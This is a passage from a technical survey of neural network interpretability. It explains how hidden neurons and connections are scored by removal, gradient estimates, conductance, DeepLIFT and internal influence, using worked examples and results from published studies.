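| h2 | −2 | x1→h2: −2, x3→h2: −2 | −4 |
| Total | +1 | | −1 |

The neuron scores add up to y, which is 1, because y is a weighted sum of h1 and h2. Another layer with its own activation functions could stop them from adding up to y. The scores of the connections into h1 also add up, since h1 has no bias and its sum never drops below zero. The scores of the connections into h2 do not, because removing either connection reduces h2 to zero.

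Rescaling a neuron changes none of these scores, because y stays the same both before and after the removal.

Removal can also find influential connections that a ranking by magnitude misses. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a single weight to zero in Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. Its accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the same as guessing. Earlier researchers had found that weight by looking for extreme activations. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two weights with the largest magnitudes, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have critical weights elsewhere, since the team did not search them for extreme activations in this experiment.

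### Zero, mean and resampled replacements

Three stand-ins are common. Zero replacement sets the activation to 0, mean replacement sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampling copies the value that the neuron takes on another example. For a dataset of just two inputs, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), they give the following scores at (1, 1, 1):

| Replacement | h1 becomes | Score of h1 | h2 becomes | Score of h2 |
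|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +3 | 0 | −2 |
| Mean of the two examples | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Value at (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The score of neuron h1 drops from the highest to zero because its activation is 3 in both examples. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing activations with mean or resampled values deletes only the information that varies across the dataset. Replacing them with zero also deletes the information that is constant.

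The same thing happens in real models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations hardly differed between questions. The model depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, so the 27% drop is weak evidence that they help to recall capitals. Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

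Replacing a neuron's output with zero is the better way to test whether the neuron can be deleted outright, while mean or resampled values are better for testing whether its response to a particular input matters. If a neuron has a high score when its output is replaced with zero but shows no importance when it is replaced with the mean, it can often still be deleted if its mean contribution is added to the biases of the next layer.

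*The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean replacement inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of different activations. Suppose the target is the squared change in y at (1, 1, 1). Replacing h2 with its mean changes y by 1, which gives 1. Resampling h2 from the two examples changes y by 0 or 2, which gives the average of 0 and 4, or 2.

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, built global scores from mean replacement. With yₙ as the output for example n, and zₙ as the output after hidden neuron k is set to its mean, the effect of the neuron on that output is

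vₖ = √[ (1/N) Σₙ (yₙ − zₙ)² ]

For the two examples above, h1 scores 0 and h2 scores 1. The signed effects of h2 are −1 and +1, so a plain average would be 0. Watanabe and colleagues use the same formula to score the effect of an input on a hidden neuron, with the neuron's activation as the target. The effect of x3 on h2 is about 0.71. In a network with several hidden layers, this score measures the combined effect of all routes from the input to the neuron, not just a single connection.

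The choice of replacement value matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) replaced the activations of the neurons most involved in grammar in seven language models, once with zeros and once with their means. In five of the models, the performance drops from the two replacements correlated at 0.988 or more. Average activations in these models were very close to zero, so the two replacements were almost the same. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports correlations between 0.80 and 0.98 for the drops in accuracy after removing sets of neurons.

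Replacing a neuron's output with its mean sometimes does more damage than replacing it with zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using image classifiers with ReLU, for which zero is a normal output. This is probably because the mean turns a neuron partly on for inputs where it should be off. At (1, 1, 0), for example, h2 is already 0, so replacing it with zero changes nothing, but replacing it with its mean of 0.5 lowers y from 3 to 2.

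### States that the network never normally enters

Setting h1 to zero at the input (1, 1, 1) leaves the example network with h1 = 0 and h2 = 1. No input with values between 0 and 1 produces that pair, because h2 reaches 1 only when x1 is 1, and h1 is then at least 2. No such input produces the resulting output of −2 either, because h2 is never larger than x1, which keeps y from falling below zero.

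Suppose a later neuron computed ReLU(−y). It would be off for every normal input, so it would play no part in the network's usual behavior. Removing h1 would switch it on, and h1's score would include the later neuron's effects.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two reasons why a removal can do damage. One is deletion, the loss of information about the input. The other is spoofing, in which the stand-in gives later layers false information, or a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant a* that does the least damage on average:

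a* = argminₐ E[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x, a) is its output with the part fixed at a, and L measures the difference. Fixing the part at any constant removes all the information it carries about x, just as setting it to zero does, so any additional damage from setting it to zero must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared replacement values for removed components in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampled values. Most of the importance measured with those three replacements was therefore a side effect of the replacement value. The components were large, and single neurons may behave differently. Finding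 the best constant also requires a separate optimization for each part, which takes a lot of compute for thousands of neurons.

Copying values from real examples does not guarantee a normal state either, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons always stay within a distance r of some center, and that (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from that center, are both normal states. Copying the first neuron's value from (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the center and therefore outside the normal range. With enough swaps, the same happens for a normal range of any shape except a box aligned with the axes. This is often harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it becomes a problem when it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use.

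Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added such hidden routes to four language models to see whether researchers could detect them. The routes were inactive on every test sentence. Two common measures of how far an altered activation is from normal ones were poor at identifying the interventions that worked through a hidden route, and on one task they did worse than chance for every model.

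A better test repeated the run while holding all later neurons within the ranges they show on normal inputs, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. It worked well unless every neuron on the hidden route stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity, compared with about 30% in one especially demanding setting in Qwen2.5-7B. These rates do not apply directly to plain removals, because Liu and Chen studied interventions meant to produce a particular answer.

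### Redundant neurons

Removing one part at a time can miss parts that back each other up. Consider two neurons with activations a = b = 1 and the output

y = min(1, a + b)

Suppose neurons a and b both output 1, and a ReLU network computes y = min(1, a + b) as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). Removing either neuron alone leaves y at 1, so each scores 0, but removing both lowers y to 0, so the pair scores 1. The gradients of y with respect to a and b are also 0, because y is flat wherever a + b is above 1, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) notes for a similar network.

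This error is the opposite of the one with h2, whose connections scored −4 in total for an effect of −2. Removing parts one at a time overstates their combined effect when the network needs all of them, and understates it when any one of them is enough. In both cases, a part's score depends on which other parts are present. For example, b scores 0 while a is present and 1 after a is removed. Shapley values average a neuron's score over such cases, which gives a and b 0.5 each.

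Testing groups of neurons reveals redundancy directly, but n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in three small language models, using questions that need two steps. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The intermediate step is Simba, and the answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those they had when the question was only who the main character is. With all 12 replaced, the models ranked the intermediate step above the right answer on 28 of 32 questions.

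Fewer than twelve neurons were usually enough. On the *Lion King* question, one model needed four, another eight and the third seven. On 17 of the 28 questions, two sets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model had been unsure, and on 4 of the 13 where it had been confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense, since a small change is enough to reverse a close decision. A target that only records whether the answer changed will therefore make neurons look more interchangeable than one that measures how much it changed.

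Training can create redundancy. Morcos and colleagues studied dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They reasoned that a network could withstand this by storing the same information in several neurons, but would use only as many as it needed to do so. As they expected, networks that had memorised random labels kept their accuracy until the share of removed neurons reached the share that dropout had switched off, and then lost it quickly.

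Morcos and colleagues also found that a neuron's preference for one class of image was a poor guide to its importance. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the correlation between this preference and the change in loss when the neuron was removed was only 0.095. A reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), showed that single neurons can matter a good deal for accuracy on particular classes even when removing them hardly changes overall accuracy. The two results are compatible because averaging over all classes can obscure large drops in a few.

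### Estimating a removal from derivatives

Scoring n neurons on p examples takes about n × p runs of the network. Mozer and Smolensky found a cheaper estimate. They imagined multiplying each neuron's activation by a gate α, which is 1 in the intact network and 0 after removal. If the error E changed at a constant rate as the gate closed, its total change would be

E(α = 0) − E(α = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α, measured at α = 1

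By the chain rule, ∂E/∂α is the neuron's activation times the gradient of the error with respect to that activation. One backward pass gives this derivative for all neurons. The same calculation works for a connection, with its weight in place of the activation.

With y as the target, the estimates for h1 and h2 at (1, 1, 1) match their true removal scores. The estimates for the four connections from the inputs equal Olden's products, so they are also right except for x3→h2, which gets −6 instead of −2. Each neuron in the redundant pair gets an estimate of 0, which misses the pair's joint effect.

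The estimate is also unreliable when the target is a loss that training has already made small. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network in which one hidden neuron handled 15 of 16 cases and another handled the single exception. With the absolute error as the target, the estimates for the two neurons were 1.49 and 0.17. With the squared error, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which ranks the neurons in the wrong order. This happens because the gradient of the squared error shrinks to zero as the output approaches the right answer.

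Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, dealt with this by using the second derivative, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If each weight uᵢ changes by δuᵢ, the loss changes by

δE = Σᵢ gᵢ·δuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ·δuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ·δuᵢ·δuⱼ + higher-order terms

where gᵢ is the first derivative for weight i, hᵢᵢ is its second derivative, and hᵢⱼ shows how two weights interact. Three assumptions leave only one term:

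- Training has reached a minimum of the loss, so every gᵢ is zero.
- The effect of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate effects, so the terms with hᵢⱼ drop out.
- The loss is close to quadratic, so the higher-order terms are negligible.

Deleting a weight means changing it by −uᵢ, which gives the score

sᵢ = hᵢᵢ·uᵢ² / 2

Suppose the correct output of the example network at (1, 1, 1) is 1 and the loss is ½(y − 1)². The connection h1→y has a weight of 1 and a second derivative of h1² = 9, so its score is 4.5. The connection h2→y has a weight of −2 and a second derivative of 1, so its score is 2. Each score equals the increase in loss from deleting that connection alone, and the scores reverse the ranking by weight magnitude. But deleting both connections makes y zero and raises the loss by 0.5, less than deleting either one alone, while the two scores add up to 6.5. The scores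 omit the interaction term, which is −6 because the two connections push y in opposite directions.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits, with 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting the weights with the lowest scores raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights. The sum of the scores predicted the actual loss well for the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the weights, and then underestimated it. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the weights with almost no drop in performance. The second derivatives take about as much computation as the gradient. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* criticizes the method for ignoring interactions between weights. Its own method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, includes them and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion, but takes much more computation.

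### Which effects can be measured?

Even an exact removal can give a useless score if its effect is smaller than the computer's rounding errors. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, looked for this problem in language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The neuron experiments used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights and 250,880 hidden neurons of the kind tested. They measured effects on the loss over the reasoning tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the written reasoning.

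Removing a single neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024. A sham change no larger than a rounding error changed the loss by about 0.0001, so the typical effect of removing a neuron was too small to measure reliably. Mishra also scored the neurons on each half of the data and compared the rankings.

| Neurons removed together | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
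| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Above 100 neurons, the correlation stayed over 0.8. The effect of a group also rose above the measurement floor at about 100.

The scores of single neurons did not add up to the score of their group. Mishra compared the two for 50 groups of 100 neurons. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the sum of the single effects was negative in all 50, so the signs disagreed in those 45. Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons, but that does not quite fit the results. The sums were typically about ten times as large as the group effects, and random errors would have produced sums of both signs. A small bias shared by all the single scores seems at least as likely. Mishra estimated neuron effects from gradients, and these estimates had a correlation of only 0.65 with the effects of true removals, too low to pass the study's own check.

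The choice of target had a larger practical effect. Mishra scored attention heads, the units of a language model that carry information between words, by replacing the output of each with its average. One ranking used the loss on the reasoning tokens, and another used the loss on the final answer. Mishra then deleted the lowest-ranked heads, 40 or 44 of 336, and tested the models on school mathematics problems. Accuracy was lower with the answer ranking than with the reasoning ranking, by 27.6 percentage points in the DeepSeek model (95% interval 18.8 to 37.3) and 32.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (26.4 to 38.6).

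The answer is a poor target for scoring heads because the model has usually stated it already in its reasoning and only needs to copy it. The loss on the answer is therefore almost zero, and few removals change it. In the DeepSeek model, one head received 97% of the total importance, so the order of the other 335 was nearly arbitrary. Removing heads according to their weight magnitude was no better, and left that model with an accuracy of about 1%.

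The result for heads is convincing for these two models, because the loss of accuracy appeared in all five repetitions with different data. It is uncertain for larger models, because in two models with seven billion weights the differences were 20.5 and −1.1 points, and both intervals included zero. All the tests used math problems.

The finding about neurons is narrower, since it comes from one model family and a flawed estimator. It also describes typical neurons, and a few exceptional ones may have large effects. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such neurons in 21 language models, including the same DeepSeek model. Setting 23 of them to zero in the DeepSeek model multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 20. They used a broader definition of a neuron than Mishra did, so the two sets are not directly comparable.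 Yavuz also found single neurons that could change a model's preferred answer. However, Yavuz looked only at neurons selected for their strong effects, and a difference between two answers is a more sensitive target than a loss averaged over many tokens.

The threshold of 100 neurons should therefore be checked before it is applied to other models. It may depend on the number format, because Mishra ran the models in a 16-bit format that Yavuz had found too coarse for single neurons in one experiment. Anyone scoring neurons by removal can easily repeat Mishra's two checks, which are to measure how much a sham change moves the target and to compare the rankings from two halves of the data. If the rankings disagree, the options are to use more data, a more precise number format or larger groups.

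## Scores from gradients along a path

Using the gradient to estimate the effect of removing a neuron or connection takes only one backward pass, but the estimate relies on the slope at a single point, so it misses any effect that has already levelled off. Path methods compute the gradient at many points between a reference input and the actual input and add up the results. They grew out of integrated gradients, which scores only the inputs, and they score hidden neurons and their incoming connections in much the same way.

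### Activation and gradient × activation

The simplest score for a neuron is its activation, which cannot show that a neuron such as h2 lowers the output. Multiplying the activation by the gradient of the target F corrects this:

score of hⱼ = hⱼ · ∂F/∂hⱼ

This is the previous section's estimate of the effect of a removal, with zero as the replacement value. It is exact for h1 and h2 because y is a weighted sum of the two neurons, so its slope is constant. Dhamdhere and colleagues use tiny artificial networks to show what goes wrong when the slope changes. In the following cases, a neuron's activation a has risen from 0 to the value shown.

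| Output | a | Actual change in the output | Gradient | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(a, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(a − 1) | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 2·min(a, 1) − a | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

The first output is saturated and no longer changes with a, so the neuron scores 0 although it produced the whole output. In the second case, the score is about a hundred times the actual change. In the third, it has the wrong sign. All three errors arise because the method applies the slope at the end to the whole path from zero.

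The first two rows correct errors in the paper's examples. One example has max instead of min, and the other sets the activation just below 1, where the gradient is 0 and nothing overshoots. The third row gives numbers for a case where the sign is wrong, a possibility the paper mentions without giving numbers.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues' own score, conductance, splits integrated gradients among the neurons of one hidden layer. The integrated gradient of input i depends on ∂F/∂xᵢ at each point of the straight path from the reference x′ to the input x. By the chain rule, that gradient is a sum with one term for each neuron hⱼ in the layer:

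∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂F/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ

Keeping only the term for neuron j gives the conductance of that neuron for input i:

Cᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

In the first hidden layer, an input can reach a neuron only through the connection between them, so Cᵢⱼ is a connection score. In a deeper layer, Cᵢⱼ combines all the routes from the input to the neuron. Summing Cᵢⱼ over the inputs gives the neuron score, and summing it over the neurons gives the feature score.

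The proof of completeness has three steps:

1. For each input, the terms Cᵢⱼ add up to the integrated gradient IGᵢ, because the chain rule splits the gradient exactly at every point of the path.
2. As α goes from 0 to 1, input i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the target changes at the rate dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ.
3. Integrating a rate of change gives the total change. The sum of all the Cᵢⱼ is therefore F(x) − F(x′).

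A ReLU neuron has no defined slope at the exact point where it switches on, but the output does not jump there, so isolated switching points do not affect the integral. The first step requires every route from the inputs to the output to pass through the chosen layer. If skip connections carry numbers past that layer, its scores leave out what those connections contribute.

### Conductance in the example network

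On the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), h1 is on from the start and h2 is on only in the last quarter. The connection x3→h2 therefore scores −2 × 3 × ¼ = −1.5, and the same calculation gives the other entries.

| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neuron score | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Every row and column adds up, and the total is the change in y. Removing connections one at a time had given −2 to each of the two links into h2, or −4 in total. Conductance divides the −2 between them in the ratio 1 to 3. If sⱼ is the weighted sum of a neuron in the first hidden layer, the formula for its connections simplifies to

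Cᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (average of ∂F/∂sⱼ along the path)

The average is the same for every connection into the neuron, so the connections share the neuron's score in proportion to weight times change in input. Scores that add up in this way no longer match the effects of single removals. For example, cutting x1→h2 raises y by 2, although the connection's score is −0.5.

Conductance avoids several faults of the earlier scores. Rescaling h1 by 10 multiplies ∂h1/∂xᵢ by 10 and divides ∂y/∂h1 by 10, so the scores stay the same. A neuron that never switches on along the path, such as ReLU(x2 − 100), scores 0 whatever its weights. In the redundant pair with output min(1, a + b), each neuron scores 0.5 if both rise together from 0 to 1, even though removing either one alone has no effect.

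The connection scores depend on the path. If x1 moved from 0 to 1 before x3 did, the whole −2 would go to x3→h2, and in the opposite order it would go to x1→h2. The neuron scores would stay at 3 and −2, because y is a weighted sum of the neurons and each neuron's score depends only on its total change. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. That is a good reason to make it the default, but x1 and x3 are not interchangeable here, so the split between them is partly a convention.

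### Computing neuron scores as a finite sum

Dhamdhere and colleagues computed conductance with additional gradient operations in the software library TensorFlow. This scaled so badly that they limited one experiment to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a much cheaper way to get the neuron scores. Moving the sum over inputs inside the integral leaves the factor Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ, which is just the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path. The neuron score is therefore

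Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ · dhⱼ/dα dα

This is the integrated-gradients formula with the hidden layer in place of the inputs, except that the activations follow whatever curve the inputs produce instead of a straight line. Shrikumar and colleagues call it neuron integrated gradients. A program can compute it in four steps:

1. Choose a number of steps n and form the inputs x⁽ᵏ⁾ = x′ + (k/n)(x − x′) for k = 0, 1, …, n.
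2. Run the network on each of them and record the activations of the hidden layer.
3. At each point from k = 1 onwards, compute the gradient of the target with respect to those activations, and multiply it by the change in each activation since the previous point.
4. Add up the products for each neuron: Cⱼ ≈ Σₖ ∂F(x⁽ᵏ⁾)/∂hⱼ · [hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)].

With four steps on the example network, h2 takes the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Its gradient is always −2, so its score is −2. One backward pass per step computes the gradients for every neuron in the layer. The same passes also give the average of ∂F/∂sⱼ, so the connection scores of the first hidden layer require almost no extra computation.

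### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT avoids the many steps by comparing only the two ends of the path. Avanti Shrikumar and two colleagues had introduced it in 2017 in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Its basic rule, called Rescale, replaces the slope of an activation function with the ratio of two changes from the reference:

mⱼ = (hⱼ − h′ⱼ) / (sⱼ − s′ⱼ)

The activation of h2 rises by 1 while its weighted sum rises by 4, from −3 to 1, so the ratio is ¼. Working backwards from y with this ratio gives x1→h2 a score of −2 × ¼ × 1 = −0.5 and x3→h2 a score of −1.5. Both scores match those from conductance. DeepLIFT's scores are also complete. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative changes that enter a neuron separately, so that they do not cancel out.

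Sundararajan and colleagues point out that this shortcut can give different feature scores to two networks that compute the same function, because ratios of finite changes do not obey the chain rule in general. For nonnegative inputs, ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2) are the same function. At (3, 1), with a zero reference, the Rescale rule gives x1 and x2 scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first version, and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

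Shrikumar and colleagues compared the methods on a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For each image, they took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from those for a black image, and reset them all at once to their black-image values. They measured the output as the top class's score before the final normalization, minus the average score over all classes. The error was the difference between the actual change in this output and the sum of the neurons' importance scores.

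| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |
| Gradient × change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |

The default rules use RevealCancel in the fully connected layers, and in the second layer they cut the error by about 43%. The other four rows are almost identical, so the gradient must have hardly changed along the path, probably because darkening an image towards black leaves most ReLU neurons in the same state when the biases are small. Path methods therefore had little chance to show an advantage on this network. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalizing from the tie, and advise against the plain product in most cases because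 of saturation. They also say that better batching would speed up their implementation of conductance.

DeepLIFT is a sensible choice for a quick survey of many neurons. Conductance is safer when the scores must not depend on how the later layers are implemented.

### Internal influence

Leino and colleagues proposed a score called internal influence, which is the average gradient of the target with respect to a neuron over a chosen set of inputs:

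χⱼ = average of ∂F/∂hⱼ over the inputs x drawn from a distribution P

If P contains a single input, the score is the plain gradient. If P contains all the photographs of one class, the scores show which neurons drive the network towards that class. If P contains the points on the straight path from a reference, the formula is conductance without the change in the neuron's activation. For the example network, this score and conductance rank the neurons in opposite orders.

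| Score | h1 | h2 | h1 after rescaling by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| Gradient × activation | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| Internal influence | 1 | −2 | 0.1 |
| Conductance | 3 | −2 | 3 |

The omission can also reverse a score's sign. In an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, a neuron computes −x and passes the result unchanged to the output. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls to −1, but the neuron's influence is +1. A ReLU neuron in the first hidden layer whose activation starts at zero can only become more active along the path, so its two scores differ in sign only if the gradient changes sign on the way. With other activation functions, or if the neuron is more active at the reference than at the input, the signs can differ even when the gradient is constant.

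Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures sensitivity, meaning how strongly the target responds to a neuron, and that only methods that divide up a total need to satisfy completeness. They derive their formula from other axioms, including that an input's score in a linear model should equal its coefficient, and that scores should depend only on how the model behaves on inputs from the chosen distribution. Integrated gradients use points such as half-darkened photographs, where a network's behavior may be unpredictable.

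A rate of response is a legitimate thing to measure, but a rate per unit of activation is a poor basis for ranking ReLU neurons because the unit is arbitrary. In the table, rescaling reduces the influence of h1 tenfold without changing the network's function.

Choosing neurons by influence worked better than choosing them by activation in Leino and colleagues' own test. They built detectors for single classes from VGG16 by keeping some of the 4,096 neurons in one layer and setting the rest to zero. The chainsaw detector found 71% of chainsaws when its neurons were chosen by influence, compared with 21% when they were chosen by activation and 14% for the full network. Four other classes showed the same order, with no false alarms. The best detectors needed less than a quarter of the neurons, and about 1% was enough to match the full network. The gains over the full network are probably overstated,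 because the researchers tried detectors of many sizes and reported the one with the best detection rate.

### The 2018 tests of conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested four scores on Inception, an image classifier with 5,484 filters, and on a smaller network with 256 filters that classifies reviews as positive or negative. They removed high-scoring filters one at a time on 100 inputs per network and correlated the scores with the drop in the output. In a separate test on Inception, they kept the highest-scoring filters for each of four sets of five labels and trained a simple linear classifier on them.

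| Score | Correlation, images | Correlation, reviews | Accuracy with 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |

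Gradient × activation best predicts the effect of removing a single filter, but this test favors it. Removing one filter changes one activation and leaves the others as they were, and gradient × activation is a linear estimate of that effect. Conductance instead uses gradients from points where all the activations are lowered together. In the redundant pair, removing either neuron alone has an effect of 0, and gradient × activation also scores each neuron 0, so the two agree perfectly. Conductance scores each neuron 0.5, which the test would count as errors, but only its scores add up to the drop of 1 when both neurons are removed.

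Gradient × activation is the better estimate of the effect of removing one neuron in these networks, and it takes one backward pass.

Selecting filters avoids that bias, and conductance did best on average in that test. The four label sets together contained roughly 400 test images, so its lead of 3 points with 20 filters could be due to chance, but its lead of 12 points with 5 filters is unlikely to be. The test measures whether high-scoring filters distinguish the labels, which is related to, but different from, their effect on the original network.

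Dhamdhere and colleagues also removed filters in order of conductance until Inception changed its prediction. Across 100 images, this took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16, and only 3 images needed more than 10. Removing the 10 filters with the highest internal influence changed 5 of the 100 predictions. They report no such figure for gradient × activation, which takes less compute, so it is unclear whether conductance is better at finding a group of filters whose removal changes the prediction.

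In the network for reviews, the researchers used the scores for separate inputs to look for filters with high conductance through the words "not good" and found three. Across about 4,000 other sentences, these filters scored highly on many phrases with negation, but also on some without it. The filters they found for "not bad" were more consistent. In this way, connection scores can suggest what a neuron responds to, which its total score cannot.

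### Recent uses and tests

The 2018 networks are small and old by current standards, and few recent experiments compare conductance directly with competing methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but note that recent benchmarks use two variants instead. One variant averages the gradient over the whole path and multiplies that average by the neuron's total change. Suppose a neuron rises from 0 to 1 only in the last quarter of the path, and the gradient is 2 there and 0 before. Conductance gives 2, but this variant gives 0.5 because its average includes the first three quarters of the path, where the neuron did not change.

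The other variant keeps the input fixed and moves only the neuron from its reference activation to its actual one. The exact integral for one neuron equals the effect of resetting that neuron alone, by the same argument as in the completeness proof. This variant therefore gives 0 to each member of a redundant pair. Arora and colleagues found it less accurate than a relevance rule that takes one backward pass instead of ten, but they did not test conductance in that experiment.

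*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applied integrated gradients to hidden neurons of the image classifier ResNet-50 on 50,000 photographs. The researchers summed the scores within each channel (the neurons of one filter) and trained a second network to find sets of channels that act together. Removing channels from these sets disabled recognition of a class more efficiently than removing channels from sets based on activations. Removing 2% of the channels in a layer greatly reduced accuracy on "black widow", with little effect on other classes. This confirms on a larger scale that activation is a weak score, but the removal test did not include gradient × activation.

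A much larger test supports multiplying the gradient by the activation rather than using either alone. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used eight scores to look for small groups of neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a prompt as explained if removing the group changed the model's prediction but removing most other neurons in the same layers did not. Groups found by the size of gradient × activation explained 9.94% of 852,263 prompts, compared with 6.31% for the gradient alone and 2.72% for activation alone. Groups with shuffled members explained 2.91%, so activation alone did no better than chance. The test did not include conductance.

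*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) applied the finite-sum version of conductance to three models that judge whether a document answers a search query. It averaged the scores over many queries to find neurons that matter for the task in general. In two of the models, hardly any neurons were in the top 1% on every unfamiliar dataset, so a list of important neurons from one dataset may not apply to another.

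Some transfers of information to separator tokens, which only mark where the query and document end, also received high scores. Other evidence suggested that those tokens carry no useful information, and Vast and colleagues concluded that a high score does not always identify a meaningful neuron. They did not test this by removing the high-scoring neurons.

*Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) uses conductance to help choose between models that handle images and text, and *Model Fusion via Retrofitting* (2025) uses it to decide which neurons to preserve when merging networks. *NeurFlow* (2025) reports that integrated gradients scored links between neurons better than most of the alternatives tested and about as well as a gradient-based form of SHAP.

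A complete score does not necessarily predict the effects of changes. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof that complete and linear feature scores, such as integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input.

### Choosing the reference and the number of steps

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference for which the prediction is neutral and the target is close to zero, such as a black image or an all-zero representation of a text. The scores then account for nearly the whole output. Sarpong and Commey list the average input, a random example from the data, and a structured stand-in, such as a blurred version of the same image, as other common choices. Vast and colleagues replaced words with the padding token that fills up short texts, as an earlier study of a similar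 model had done.

Each neuron's reference is its activation at the reference input, and it need not be zero. If the reference input for the example network is (1, 1, 0), h1 is 3 at both ends of the path and scores 0, h2 scores −2, and the only connection with a nonzero score is x3→h2, also with −2. If no reference input is clearly right, computing the scores for several shows which conclusions depend on the choice.

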